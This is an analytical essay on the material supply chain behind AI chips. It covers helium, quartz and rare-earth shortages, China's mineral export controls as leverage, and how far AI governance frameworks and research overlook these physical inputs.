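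However, the test was easier than it looks, because a slump in the memory-chip market began later that year and manufacturers needed less neon while new suppliers were getting started.

### Quartz at Spruce Pine in 2024

Spruce Pine, a town of about 2,200 people in North Carolina, has some of the purest quartz deposits in the world. Two mining companies there supply 70–90% of the world's high-purity quartz, according to Konvoy's investor newsletter *Semiconductor's Reliance on North Carolina* (2026). The range is wide because the companies publish little. Both halted operations on 26 September 2024 ahead of Hurricane Helene, which then destroyed more than 30 miles of the region's only railway line.

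Sibelco, the larger company, had restarted some production by mid-October, and The Quartz Corp followed. Quartz doesn't decay, and both the miners and their customers had stocks, although nobody published a total. The solar industry also uses high-purity quartz crucibles, so chipmakers could have outbid solar manufacturers if supplies ran short. No loss of chip output was reported, and the interruption was too short for anyone to develop substitutes.

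The Spruce Pine closure stopped a far larger share of supply than the neon shortage did, but it lasted only a few weeks. It is good evidence that the industry can survive a short closure, but very weak evidence about a year-long one, when crucible makers would have to rely on synthetic silica and less pure deposits elsewhere.

### Helium in 2026

The helium shortage of 2026 lasted much longer. On 2 March QatarEnergy, Qatar's state energy company, announced it had stopped producing liquefied natural gas after attacks on its plants during the US–Iran war, according to Caixin's *Qatar Helium Shutdown Adds New Risk to Chip Supply Chain* (2026). Qatar had produced 63 of the world's 190 million cubic metres of helium in 2025, so the shutdown removed about a third of the world's supply. The Strait of Hormuz, the sea route out of the Gulf, also closed. Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an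 alternative to helium?* (2026) describes the shortage as ongoing in November.

Taiwan looked especially vulnerable. It bought nearly 88% of its imported rare gases from Qatar in 2025, according to *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat* warned that the loss would affect chip factories within weeks.

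Chip factories can't keep large stocks of helium because a transport tank holds the liquid for only about 45 days before it boils off, according to Báo Hà Tĩnh's *Khủng hoảng heli bủa vây ngành chip và bán dẫn*. The large stocks are in underground salt caverns. One in Texas, which the gas company Linde opened in 2025, can hold more than 3 billion cubic feet (about 83 million cubic metres). If full, it could supply every chipmaker in the world for more than a year and a half. These stocks are private, since the US government sold its own helium reserve in 2024.

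Gas companies drew on the caverns and sent American helium to Asia. CBS News reported in October that American exports had risen 70% since the war began. From the 2025 level of 38 million cubic metres, a 70% rise adds about 27 million a year, or just over 40% of Qatar's lost output. The American share of Taiwan's helium and other rare gases rose from under 4% in 2025 to nearly 60% in the first half of 2026, according to 聯合新聞網.

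Other users lost out, much as one would expect if chipmakers can outbid them. A supplier offered a University of Chicago laboratory half the helium the lab had used the year before, and its scientists had to decide which machines to give up. But some chipmakers were less protected than others. One of Polar Semiconductor's three suppliers also rationed the helium it sold to the company.

Helium spot prices tripled, but large chipmakers could easily afford the increase. At the 2025 base price of about $12 per cubic metre, a quarter of the world's helium costs $570 million a year. At triple that price, it costs $1.7 billion a year, an eighth of what TSMC alone invested in the third quarter of 2026.

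TSMC said in June that it expected no significant impact, and the European chipmakers Infineon and STMicroelectronics also reported no disruption. Companies have an interest in reassuring investors, but other evidence supports their statements. SK hynix's revenue and prices imply that it shipped slightly more memory in the third quarter, while Qatari helium was still cut off. In November, Sophia Hayes, a chemist at Washington University in St. Louis, told Marketplace that she hadn't heard of any companies shutting their plants.

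Nobody found a practical substitute for helium. Moses Chan, a physicist at Penn State University, told Marketplace that neon might cost 10,000 times as much as helium. Quantity would be an even harder limit than price, because the world produces only about 0.8 million cubic metres of neon a year, less than 2% of the volume of helium that chipmakers use. Stocks, rerouted shipments and cuts to other users' supply covered the shortfall.

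The argument that chipmakers can outbid other buyers has therefore held up for the loss of a third of the helium supply. Losing American helium as well would bring the total loss to 76%, about the point at which outbidding others would no longer be enough. Most American helium comes from a single plant in Wyoming, so a long breakdown there, with Qatar still cut off, would take more than half of the world's production off the market. American sales were also only 81 million cubic metres in 2025, so exports can't stay at their new level indefinitely without further draining the caverns or taking gas from American users.

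It is unclear how long the shortage will last. Phil Kornbluth, a helium consultant, said in Marketplace's *Helium is back on the U.S. list of 'critical materials'* (2026) that it would probably end if the strait reopened. But Qatar has said its damaged gas complex needs at least three years to return to full operation, and Qatar hasn't made clear how badly the helium equipment was hit.

### Using less and storing more

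When a material runs short, buyers usually use less of it before they switch to something else. Akimitsu reports that manufacturers have cut the rare earths in each unit of product by nearly 30% since 2010, although they still have no good replacement for rare-earth magnets. Engineers long expected aluminium to replace copper on a large scale once copper cost three times as much as aluminium. The ratio has been above three and a half for most of the past five years, but the large-scale switch hasn't happened. Recycling is also limited. Recyclers recover less than 5% of rare-earth magnets at the end of their life, while recycled copper supplies about a third of world use.

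Stockpiling is a better option for materials that make up a tiny share of costs, because even a large stock is cheap. At the 2025 import price, two years of American gallium consumption would cost about $22 million. Gallium, germanium and quartz keep for years, but helium is harder to store because it leaks and needs caverns or constant cooling.

A stockpile also has to hold materials in a form that factories can use. The gallium arsenide wafers that the United States imported in 2025 contained about 53 tonnes of gallium, nearly three times as much as American manufacturers consumed as metal. If those imports stopped, laser makers with a stockpile of gallium metal would still need someone to turn it into wafers.

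## Chokepoints and the power to withhold supplies

China deliberately restricted exports of gallium, germanium and rare earths, and relaxed some of the restrictions as part of a trade deal. Other shortages were not attempts to put pressure on chipmakers or their governments: a hurricane closed the quartz mines at Spruce Pine, and a war stopped Qatar's helium supply. A large market share alone does not give a government the power to withhold supplies, and using that power gives buyers a reason to look for other suppliers.

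### Concentration, bottlenecks and chokepoints

A market is concentrated when a few suppliers hold most of it. A chokepoint is a supply that one firm or state can withhold and that others cannot quickly replace. People use "concentrated market", "chokepoint" and "bottleneck" interchangeably, probably because all three can apply to the same input, but often only one does.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) was probably the bottleneck in accelerator production in late 2026, and only three firms make it in quantity. But a customer refused by one of them could still bid for memory from the other two. Gallium did not limit accelerator production that year, and Chinese plants could have made far more of it than the world used. It is still a chokepoint, because China can refuse to export it and no other country could fill the gap for years. An analyst who looks only for shortages will miss a chokepoint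 like gallium until the supplier withholds it.

### When a supplier can use its position

The economist Albert Hirschman explained in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) how ordinary trade can give a state power over its partners. His main example was Nazi Germany's trade with south-eastern Europe. By 1938 Germany accounted for more than half of Bulgaria's trade, but Bulgaria for only 1 or 2% of Germany's. Losing this trade would have been disastrous for Bulgaria but only a nuisance for Germany. Germany's power came from that difference and from the time Bulgaria would have needed to find other markets.

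Hirschman studied pairs of countries, while the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), studied networks, such as those for payments and data, which tend to grow around a few hubs. A state with legal authority over a hub can collect information from what passes through it, which they call the panopticon effect, or cut an opponent off from it, which they call the chokepoint effect. In 2012, under American and European pressure, SWIFT, the Belgium-based service that carries messages between banks, disconnected Iranian banks, and Iran had no comparable service to use instead.

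Taken together, these works suggest that a state can use a supply as leverage if:

- few others sell it;
- buyers have no quick substitute and can't live off stocks for long;
- the state has legal control over the supplier;
- carrying out the threat would cost the state less than it costs the target.

Taiwan could not credibly threaten to withhold AI chips from the United States, even though it controls most of the supply. TSMC makes nearly all leading AI chips, nobody could replace it for years, and Taiwan's government can require licences for its exports. But American customers provide most of TSMC's revenue, and Taiwan relies on the United States for military support, so cutting those customers off would hurt Taiwan at least as much as the United States.

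Firms that control a chokepoint rarely have a reason to withhold supplies. ASML would lose about €240 million in revenue if it refused to sell a customer an EUV machine. But a government can have political aims that justify losing the sale.

### Akimitsu's index of concentration

In a working paper, Akimitsu tries to show where in the AI supply chain this kind of power might lie. He measures concentration at each stage with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the same sum of squared market shares that he uses to compare mining with refining. A firm with 90% of a market contributes 90² = 8,100 points. If ten firms share the rest equally, they add 10 points (10 × 1²), while a single rival with the remaining 10% adds 100. Akimitsu leaves out suppliers that his sources group as "others", so his figures are minimums.

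Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same score.

| Stage | Shares belong to | Index | Equivalent number of equal suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | Firms | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud computing | Firms | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Chip-design software | Firms | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| HBM | Firms | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging (CoWoS) | Firms | 8,100 | 1.2 |
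| EUV lithography machines | Firms | about 10,000 | 1.0 |
| Rare-earth processing | Countries | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Gallium production | Countries | 9,804 | 1.0 |

American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated when it scores above 1,800 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index. Akimitsu concludes that regulators focus on AI models, the least concentrated part of the supply chain, while the most concentrated parts are mostly abroad, where competition law can't reach them.

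The general pattern is believable, but the paper is one economist's work and some of the numbers are weak. The figure for model use comes from OpenRouter, a service that software developers use to send requests to many models. Its data doesn't include people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly. If one company had half of all use, the index would be at least 2,500, above the score for chip-design software. The packaging figure is high partly because CoWoS is TSMC's own process, and including Intel's rival method would lower it.

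The table also measures some stages by firm and others by country. Grouping firms by country can only raise the index, because the square of a sum is larger than the sum of the squares. Akimitsu's HBM score matches market shares of 57%, 22% and 21% for the three makers. Two of them are South Korean, so the same market scores about 6,600 by country. His figures for the developers of frontier models rise from about 490 by firm to more than 5,000 by country. Among the stages he measures by firm, concentration rises towards the raw material, except that copper mining, at the far end of the chain, scores 1,206, less than cloud computing.

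A high score also can't show whether anyone could use the position as leverage. Akimitsu acknowledges that the index measures shares rather than market power. TSMC's packaging and China's rare-earth processing have the same score of 8,100, but only China has used its position to pressure the United States.

### China's controls on minerals

In August 2023, China began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium. On 3 December 2024, it banned exports of both to the United States, along with antimony and superhard materials. The ban came a day after Washington tightened its chip controls, according to Caras y Caretas' *China prorroga hasta el 27 de enero la pausa al veto*.

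In April 2025, after President Donald Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths. They include yttrium, which protects the inside of etching machines, and dysprosium and terbium, which go into strong magnets. In October it added five more rare earths and some processing technology. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) notes that China also claimed control for the first time over foreign products made with Chinese rare earths, as the United States had long done for products made with its semiconductor technology.

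The October rules explicitly mentioned chips and AI. Under the commerce ministry's Announcement No. 61, Chinese officials would decide case by case whether to allow exports for making logic chips at 14 nanometres or finer, memory chips with at least 256 layers, or the equipment and materials for either. The same applied to exports for research on AI with potential military uses. The logic-chip clause would have covered every leading accelerator. The memory-chip threshold fits flash storage rather than HBM, which has far fewer layers.

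China suspended the October rules in November 2025, before the parts on foreign-made goods took effect, as part of a truce that Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, reached in South Korea. It also suspended its ban on mineral exports to the United States. On 9 November 2026 the ministry extended the pause on the October rules by two months, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). On 24 November it did the same for the ban on exports to the United States, according to VOA.

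| Chinese measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Licences for gallium and germanium (2023) | In force |
| Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States (2024) | On hold until 27 January 2027 |
| Ban on exports to American military users (2024) | In force |
| Licences for seven rare earths (April 2025) | In force |
| Wider rare-earth rules, including the chip and AI clauses (October 2025) | On hold until 10 January 2027 |

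Press reports of a "pause" can therefore mislead. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, confirms that the ban on supplying American military users remained in place. The shortages of 2026 came largely from licensing requirements that China never suspended.

### Prices, trade and shortages

Kitco's *Niche metals test West’s resilience to Chinese export curbs* (2026) reports that gallium and germanium prices are nine to ten times their 2023 levels. In November 2026, foreign buyers paid 12 times the Chinese price for gallium, 20 times for dysprosium and about 125 times for yttrium oxide, according to *比中国贵125倍！欧洲日本百万美元难买氧化钇* (王, 2026), an article in the nationalist Chinese outlet Guancha that draws on Bloomberg and customs data. A tonne of yttrium oxide cost $9,144 in China and about $1.15 million in Europe. If traders could export freely, they would buy in China and sell in Europe until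 the price gap roughly matched the cost of transport, so the gap shows how tightly China controls exports. However, the foreign market is so thin that a few desperate buyers can set the price.

Japan has had the most trouble getting yttrium. China exported 887 tonnes of yttrium oxide to Japan in the first nine months of 2025 and 18 tonnes in the same months of 2026. Japanese buyers turned to South Korea, the United States and others, but total imports still fell by about 70%, to 294 tonnes. These figures imply that imports from outside China rose from some 90 tonnes to about 276, which replaced roughly a fifth of what Japan lost. Some of the imports from other countries may be Chinese material that was shipped indirectly or came from foreign warehouses.

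At the Chinese price, the 869 tonnes that Japan lost were worth about $8 million, a trivial sum for China's economy. In this respect, yttrium fits Hirschman's account even better than Bulgaria's trade did.

Withholding a material can also hurt the supplier, China included, when foreign firms turn that material into a product the supplier needs. Mitsui Kinzoku, a Japanese company, planned to buy Chinese yttrium, turn it into coating material for chipmaking equipment and sell some of it back to China. In August it said it had no coating material to spare for Chinese customers.

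Licences also restrict trade beyond their written terms. 王 reports that some Chinese suppliers hesitate to ship even with a licence because a buyer might resell the material to a forbidden user. China exported about 60 tonnes of yttrium oxide to the United States in March 2026, none in May or June, and some again in July.

Most of the documented damage has been outside AI. Ford had to close its Chicago plant in 2025 because it ran out of magnets, according to Antena 3's *China produce 94% din magneții permanenți ai lumii*. In February 2026 two North American coating companies said a yttrium shortage had forced them to pause some production. The Japanese memory-chip maker Kioxia said in the autumn that the shortage had not affected its output. Chipmakers get coated parts through several layers of suppliers, so a long shortage could still affect them once those suppliers' stocks run out.

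Kern (2026), in *Yttrium’s 125-Fold Price Gap Looms Over Trump-Xi Talks In Shenzhen*, cites an IEA warning that the October rules could put $6.5 trillion a year of production outside China at risk. That figure is the value of goods that depend on the minerals. Actual losses would probably be much smaller, because manufacturers would use scarce material for their most valuable products first.

### What Washington conceded

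The United States made concessions after China restricted rare earths. In mid-2025 it lifted recent restrictions on chip-design software as part of a deal to speed up rare-earth exports. Under a truce that autumn, it cut tariffs on Chinese goods and suspended for a year a rule that extended its export blacklist to companies at least half owned by firms already on it.

*China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce*, a Bloomberg article in The Straits Times, credits China's mineral controls with helping to make Washington back down. The timing supports this, and the magnet shortage gave American manufacturers a strong reason to lobby for a deal. But China made concessions too, and the tariffs were also costly for American importers, so nobody can say how much Washington would have conceded without the mineral controls.

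Washington kept its controls on advanced AI chips despite the threat. In November 2026, days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, it tightened the rules on Chinese firms' use of chips in overseas data centres. China said the new rules broke the truce and warned of countermeasures, but then extended the pause on its mineral ban. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* quotes Zhao Minghao of Fudan University as saying that Beijing "retains a re-escalation switch". Beijing could easily have retaliated by letting the suspension lapse, but it seems to have valued stable relations and lower tariffs more at that point.

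So even with a near-monopoly, carrying out the threat was risky for China, because Washington could retaliate in other markets. China loses little by withholding yttrium, but it could lose a great deal in the trade war that might follow. Any account that looks at one material at a time leaves out this risk.

The truce was in trouble again by early December. American officials complained that China had not delivered the rare earths it had promised. Washington proposed new 20% tariffs on Chinese goods. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. additional tariffs on China, other economies* (2026) reports that the proposal exempted goods covered by a September tariff-cutting deal. The Business Times' *China rejects US business-risk warning, says curbs hurt firms* reports that Washington threatened to double the rate if talks collapsed, and that China imposed export controls on advanced robots. Trump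 and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, before either suspension ran out.

### Why leverage weakens with use

Withholding a material is most effective before buyers take the risk seriously. Once a government has done it, buyers build refineries, change their designs and hold larger stocks, and high prices help to pay for alternatives. The next cut-off therefore hurts them less.

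This has been very slow for gallium. More than two years after the first controls, China still had about 99% of primary production. S&P Global's estimates, reported by Kitco, suggest faster change by 2030 if all the announced projects open. The last two columns of the table are derived from those estimates.

| Metal | Capacity outside China, tonnes a year | Share of outside demand still dependent on China | Tonnes still needed from China |
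|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium, end of 2026 | 20 | 97% | 678 |
| Gallium, 2030 | 386 | 65% | about 720 |
| Germanium, 2026 | 31 | 85% | 177 |
| Germanium, 2030 | 126 | 52% | about 140 |

Dependence on China is projected to fall in percentage terms for both metals. But gallium demand is growing so quickly that the rest of the world would need slightly more Chinese gallium in 2030 than in 2026, despite a nearly twentyfold increase in its own capacity. A cut-off in 2030 would therefore affect a smaller share of demand than one in 2026, but would remove at least as much gallium. The projections assume that every project succeeds, and several have yet to reach commercial production.

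Design changes can help sooner. One optics company told Reuters that it had halved its germanium use in 18 months by switching materials in some products and buying from Western suppliers.

China's leverage is weakening more for some rare earths than for others. Investing News Network's *Rare Earths in 2026* (2026) reports that the light rare earths that make up most of a magnet's rare-earth content were oversupplied outside China. Heavy rare earths such as dysprosium were still in acutely short supply. By the end of September, dysprosium oxide cost about 16 times as much in Europe as in China, up from seven times in June.

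Japan's experience suggests how long it takes to secure a new supply of heavy rare earths. The trading company Sojitz began working with Lynas, an Australian producer, in 2011, after China restricted rare-earth exports to Japan. Sojitz received its first dysprosium and terbium from the Lynas plant in Malaysia in October 2025. Lynas does not plan to produce yttrium there until 2028.

Cheap Chinese supply ended gallium production in Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan, and it could also put new refineries out of business. China can slow the loss of its leverage by relaxing its controls and exporting more, and investors who know this may refuse to lend.

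A guaranteed minimum price protects against that. The Pentagon has promised MP Materials, which runs a rare-earth mine in California, at least $110 per kilogram for two light rare earths for ten years. *Can price floors fund rare earth projects beyond China?* reports that the company booked $8.1 million under the guarantee in the third quarter of 2026. That is a cheap way to keep a supplier in business, although the guarantee does not cover yttrium or gallium.

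China has also acted against the companies building alternatives. In June 2026 it put export controls on ten American firms, including MP Materials and USA Rare Earth. Shanghai Metals Market's *China Hits Back* considers the effect on magnet exports largely symbolic but expects higher costs and delays for American rare-earth projects. China presented the move as retaliation for a Pentagon blacklist, so slowing competitors may not have been its main aim.

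Stockpiles could weaken a supplier's leverage sooner than refineries could, since a buyer with two years of stock can wait out a six-month cut-off. Nobody outside Japan's government knows how much yttrium it holds, and an analyst at the price-reporting firm Argus told Bloomberg that the size of global stocks is just as unclear. This makes it hard for either side to tell when a shortage would force concessions. Buyers do better to stockpile early, because a country that starts during a shortage pays the highest price and takes material from factories that need it.

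Importing countries can also work together. The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure supplies for chips and AI, from mineral refining to data centres. Seven countries signed its declaration at the start, and by late 2026 its members included about 26 countries and the European Union. Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands, all important to chipmaking, are members, and Taiwan is an observer. Members such as Australia and Kazakhstan could supply or refine minerals that the others now buy from China.

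A group as large as Pax Silica could guarantee enough demand to make new refineries viable, which one small buyer could not do. But its declaration isn't binding, and the best-known American contribution to a related investment fund is $250 million, far less than the $3.5 billion that Australia and the United States have pledged to critical-mineral projects. Pax Silica shows that governments want to reduce their dependence, but there is little evidence so far that it has helped them do so.

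The Pentagon's experience shows how hard it is to replace Chinese minerals. From 1 January 2027, it will not be allowed to buy strong rare-earth magnets that contain material mined or refined in China. But Interfax's *США оставят исключения в запрете минерального сырья из Китая* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Pentagon would allow exceptions for Chinese minerals. Its contractors had warned that they could not deliver missiles and engines if they had to rely only on American and friendly suppliers.

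## Whether governance analyses leave the supply chain out, and why

Governments that bargain over yttrium and gallium know that AI depends on physical supplies. Akimitsu and *Hardware is an AI Ethics Problem* criticize a different group, the scholars, regulators and companies that study the risks of AI and decide how to manage them. Whether the criticism is fair depends on what counts as leaving the supply chain out.

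Some analysts don't mention chips, energy or materials at all. Others mention them only as a source of harm, such as data-centre emissions or child labour in cobalt mines, and never ask what would happen to AI if the supply stopped. An analyst can also describe the hardware accurately and then reach conclusions that would be the same without it. Tim Hwang complained about this in *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), observing that writers on AI often pointed out how much computing power had grown and then went no further.

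Leaving out the supply chain is not necessarily a mistake. For example, an auditor who checks hiring software for bias does not need to know where the tungsten in the chips came from.

### What people mean by "AI supply chain"

The phrase "AI supply chain" often refers to software, so its growing use doesn't show that people are paying attention to mines and chip factories. Muldoon and colleagues compared five works and found five meanings. One was about software production, another about datasets, models and the firms that sell them, a third about cloud services, and a fourth about data labelling. Only the fifth, by Ana Valdivia, traced the supply chain as far back as minerals.

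Lawmakers use "value chain" in a similarly narrow way. Article 25 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) sets out responsibilities "along the AI value chain" for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. A firm that puts its own name on someone else's high-risk system takes over the original provider's duties. Providers must also have written agreements with suppliers of tools, services and components specifying the information the providers need. The Act's preamble gives examples such as model training, testing and integration into software, though a chip might also count as a component.

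In its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asks organisations to plan for supply-chain issues, including problems with third-party software and data. Sheh and Geappen (2025) note in *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* that the framework mentions supply chains only in passing. NIST's 2024 companion document on generative AI lists value-chain problems, which involve untraceable components such as improperly obtained data, and the environmental impacts of heavy computing as separate risks.

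Sheh and Geappen define the AI supply chain as everyone who contributes to an AI system's output, sorted into data, models, programs and infrastructure. They include hardware under infrastructure but don't mention energy or raw materials in the definition. In one example, the "ingredients" of a program that summarises meetings are the model and its training data, any later specialised training, the documents the program retrieves, its standing instructions and the surrounding software.

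That list suits their purpose. A doctor who relies on a summary needs to know whether the model invents test results, and where the copper came from doesn't affect that. A chip shortage could plausibly cause only one of the dangers they list for this system, which is that the system quietly degrades or becomes unavailable.

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* covers more of the hardware and includes companies such as ASML and TSMC. But its automated search starts from 36 organisations, mostly model developers, and looks for news of their partnerships and investments. A gallium refinery would appear only if an article about one of those organisations mentioned it. The dataset sorts relationships into layers such as hardware, data and models, but has no layer for raw materials. Energy is one of 117 topic tags. Sarah Cen and her co-authors acknowledge that the map is most complete around the large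 model developers.

Foster (2025), in *Openness in AI and downstream governance*, finds that economists and sociologists who study AI value chains have mostly examined how developers obtain data and computing infrastructure, and says they neglect how other industries use the finished models. This is nearly the opposite of Akimitsu's complaint. Both can be right, because Foster is describing researchers who study where the money and power in AI lie, while Akimitsu mainly criticises regulators and scholars who concentrate on models.

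### What laws and official reports cover

The AI Act does deal with physical inputs outside its value-chain article. Developers of general-purpose models must document the computing used in training and the model's known or estimated energy consumption, and show this documentation to the authorities on request. Openly released models are exempt unless they pose systemic risk as defined in the Act. The Act also provides for technical standards that would help reduce AI's use of energy and other resources.

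Compute affects which rules apply under the EU AI Act. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, and so may pose systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. GPT-4 took about twice that. Developers of models above this threshold have extra duties, including testing for dangerous capabilities and reporting serious incidents. But the Act uses compute only as a sign of what a model can do. Its documentation duties don't require developers to report where their chips come from, or whether an earthquake in Taiwan could cut off their supply.

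From what has been measured, American federal documents pay less attention to physical inputs. In *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) examined 684 laws, orders, proposals and other documents on AI from January 2020 to January 2026. Only 38 mentioned environmental harm, and two scored as covering it well, which required clear governance measures, usually described in at least a paragraph.

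An AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, classified the documents. The researchers chose it after comparing several models with human experts on only six documents, so the figure of two could easily be off by a few. The collection also leaves out most laws that apply to every industry, so a limit on power-station emissions would not count, even if it affected every data centre in the country. Hung and colleagues warn that low coverage in these documents doesn't prove that a risk is poorly governed.

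The International AI Safety Report, a scientific review backed by about 30 governments, is evidence against the claim that governance analyses generally neglect the supply chain. Its first edition, in January 2025, examined whether chips, electricity, data and money would allow training runs to keep growing until 2030. It also covered the environmental effects of AI and the dangers of relying on a few suppliers. The 2026 edition lists shortages of data or energy as possible reasons AI progress might slow before 2030.

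### Counting mentions of harm

Researchers who reviewed AI guidelines and risk lists mostly counted mentions of environmental harm, which is only part of the subject. In 2019 Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena reviewed 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines and found transparency in 73 of them but sustainability in only 14. Even those 14 may not have discussed AI's own use of resources, because the team also counted calls to use AI to protect the environment. In 2020 Thilo Hagendorff compared 22 sets of guidelines and found that hardly any mentioned AI's hidden inputs, such as energy, raw materials and poorly paid data labelling.

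More recent risk lists cover the environment more often. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) collects published frameworks that classify AI risks. The March 2026 version contains 1,725 risks from 74 documents.

| Collection | What the researchers counted | Share of documents |
|---|---|---|
| 84 ethics guidelines, 2019 | Sustainability | 17% |
| 74 risk frameworks, March 2026 | Environmental harm | 38% |
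| 684 US federal documents, 2020–2026 | Environmental harm, any mention | 6% |
| The same 684 documents | Environmental harm, good coverage | 0.3% |

The percentages are not directly comparable, because a risk framework is supposed to list every important risk, whereas a federal document may deal with only one topic, such as AI in military procurement. But environmental harm makes up only about 4% of the individual risks in the repository, so even the frameworks that include it usually give it little space.

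Slattery and colleagues' repository sorts AI risks into 24 types, and Hung's team uses the same ones. None of the 24 is the loss of chips, power or materials. Hardware appears mainly as a possible security weakness, and the energy and materials it uses count as environmental harm. Supply failures are missing because the repository collects risks that AI creates, while a helium shortage is a risk to AI. An analyst who uses such a list as a checklist will therefore not find supply failures there.

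The frameworks also mainly covered what happens after a model's release, whereas mining and chipmaking come well before it. Of the more than 700 risks in the repository's first edition, 65% arose after deployment and 10% during development, according to MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, CSAIL.

These counts were not designed to measure how often analysts overlook AI's dependence on physical inputs. A better count could use the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026), which covers more than 1,000 governance documents that researchers have already sorted by risk, industry and stage of development. They could add categories for chips, energy and materials. It would be harder to judge whether an input affected a document's conclusions, because someone would have to read the argument rather than look for a mention.

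*The case for a broader approach to AI assurance* (Thomas, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) criticises a similar gap in assurance, the audits, impact assessments and certificates that companies use to show that an AI system is lawful and works properly. The paper sorts harms by stage, from resource extraction to deployment, and by whether they fall on individuals, groups or whole societies. Assurance mostly covers harm to individuals after deployment and generally misses pollution from mining, exploited workers and the energy used in training. As one example, the paper cites an estimate that more than 40,000 children work in cobalt mining in the Democratic Republic of Congo.

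Thomas and colleagues accept that the harm isn't specific to AI, since the same mines supply laptops and phones, but argue that AI audits should build on the supply-chain checks other industries already use. That is a reasonable answer about responsibility. But their argument would be just as strong if cobalt were plentiful and easy to replace. It doesn't address whether a shortage could hold AI back, so an assurance system that met all their demands could still miss every chokepoint.

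### What AI companies' safety frameworks cover

Leading AI developers publish frameworks that set out which dangerous capabilities they test for and what precautions they will take if a model has them. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, for example, tracks capabilities related to biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. These frameworks are mainly about the model, which makes sense for much of what they cover, because a model that can explain how to make a pathogen can do so regardless of how many chips it runs on.

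Compute does appear in some governance documents. Anthropic's October 2024 policy required new tests once a model's effective compute had grown fourfold in the risky areas. Like the AI Act, the policy treated compute as a warning sign that capability might have grown.

Leaving out chips is harder to justify when analyzing AI self-improvement, because AI research needs hardware for experiments. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model reaches the highest self-improvement threshold if it becomes a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keeps this up for several months. Any shortage of chips would show up in the measured speed of progress, but not in a test of the model's research skill.

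### Analysts who start from the hardware

Several well-known works put hardware at the centre of AI policy. Hwang complained about the neglect of hardware, but also examined how chip designs and supply chains might shape the future of AI. In *The Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2021), Saif Khan, Alexander Mann and Dahlia Peterson of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology went through chip production step by step to find where the United States and its allies had the most leverage. Their whole argument depended on facts about the supply chain, such as their estimate that American firms contributed 39% of its value, firms in allied countries and regions another 53%, and Chinese firms 6%.

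Jai Vipra and Sarah Myers West's *Computational Power and AI* (2023), written for the AI Now Institute, argues that a few companies' control of chips and cloud computing limits who can build AI, and it considers remedies from competition law. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, published a 2025 study by Leonardo Gambacorta and Vatsala Shreeti that divides the AI supply chain into hardware, cloud computing, data, models and applications. Sheh and Geappen single out the study's warning about dependence on Nvidia and TSMC.

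The work of Sastry and colleagues belongs to compute governance, a field that studies how to regulate AI through its chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a recent example, assesses which controls on AI hardware could help enforce regulations or verify treaties.

Some AI governance research does cover hardware. The gap is mostly between groups of specialists, who look at different parts of the subject. Security analysts and compute-governance researchers treat chips as something a government can count or withhold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* does not cover how much chip area and electricity its controls would use, or which companies and governments would support them. Ethics researchers such as Thomas and colleagues study the mines and the electricity as harms. Risk lists mostly start with the finished model.

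Chips also get far more attention than the inputs behind them. A reader could learn a great deal about Nvidia and TSMC from these works without learning about helium or the wait for electrical transformers. The complaint that governance analyses leave out the supply chain is therefore much stronger for raw materials and electric power as limits on AI than for compute.

Some writers state the complaint too broadly. Herrera (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*, writes that people often analyse AI's capabilities apart from the infrastructure behind them, and infrastructure apart from the finance that pays for it. He offers this as a reading of the literature, without counting papers, and describes his own propositions as conceptual rather than tested. *Hardware is an AI Ethics Problem* says that research on the ethics and governance of semiconductor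 infrastructure is largely absent from four conferences on computing and society (FAccT, CHI, CSCW and AIES). That claim would be easier to check, by going through the conferences' published papers.

### Why the gap exists

The simplest explanation is that AI laws regulate AI systems. A legislator writing rules for recruitment software can easily identify the product, the seller and the people it might harm. Regulating a model is also practical, because one safeguard added by the developer can reduce the risks of thousands of later uses.

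An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University reviews the AI Act, the NIST framework, the research agenda of Britain's AI Security Institute and US guidance for federal agencies. It criticises several of them for focusing too narrowly on technical systems, and often on models. It argues for also considering the people and organisations around a system, but it suggests intervening only in datasets, models, organisational processes and professional training. Even critics of model-centred governance may therefore look to the users of AI rather than to the mines and factories.

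Governments deal with the physical inputs under other laws. The American CHIPS and Science Act and the European Chips Act subsidise chip factories, and grid regulators decide who gets power. This division of work is sensible, and it probably explains most of the omission from AI legislation. It causes trouble when neither of two departments takes responsibility for a question. An AI regulator may assume that someone else is watching the supply of electrical transformers, while the energy ministry has no view on how much AI the country needs.

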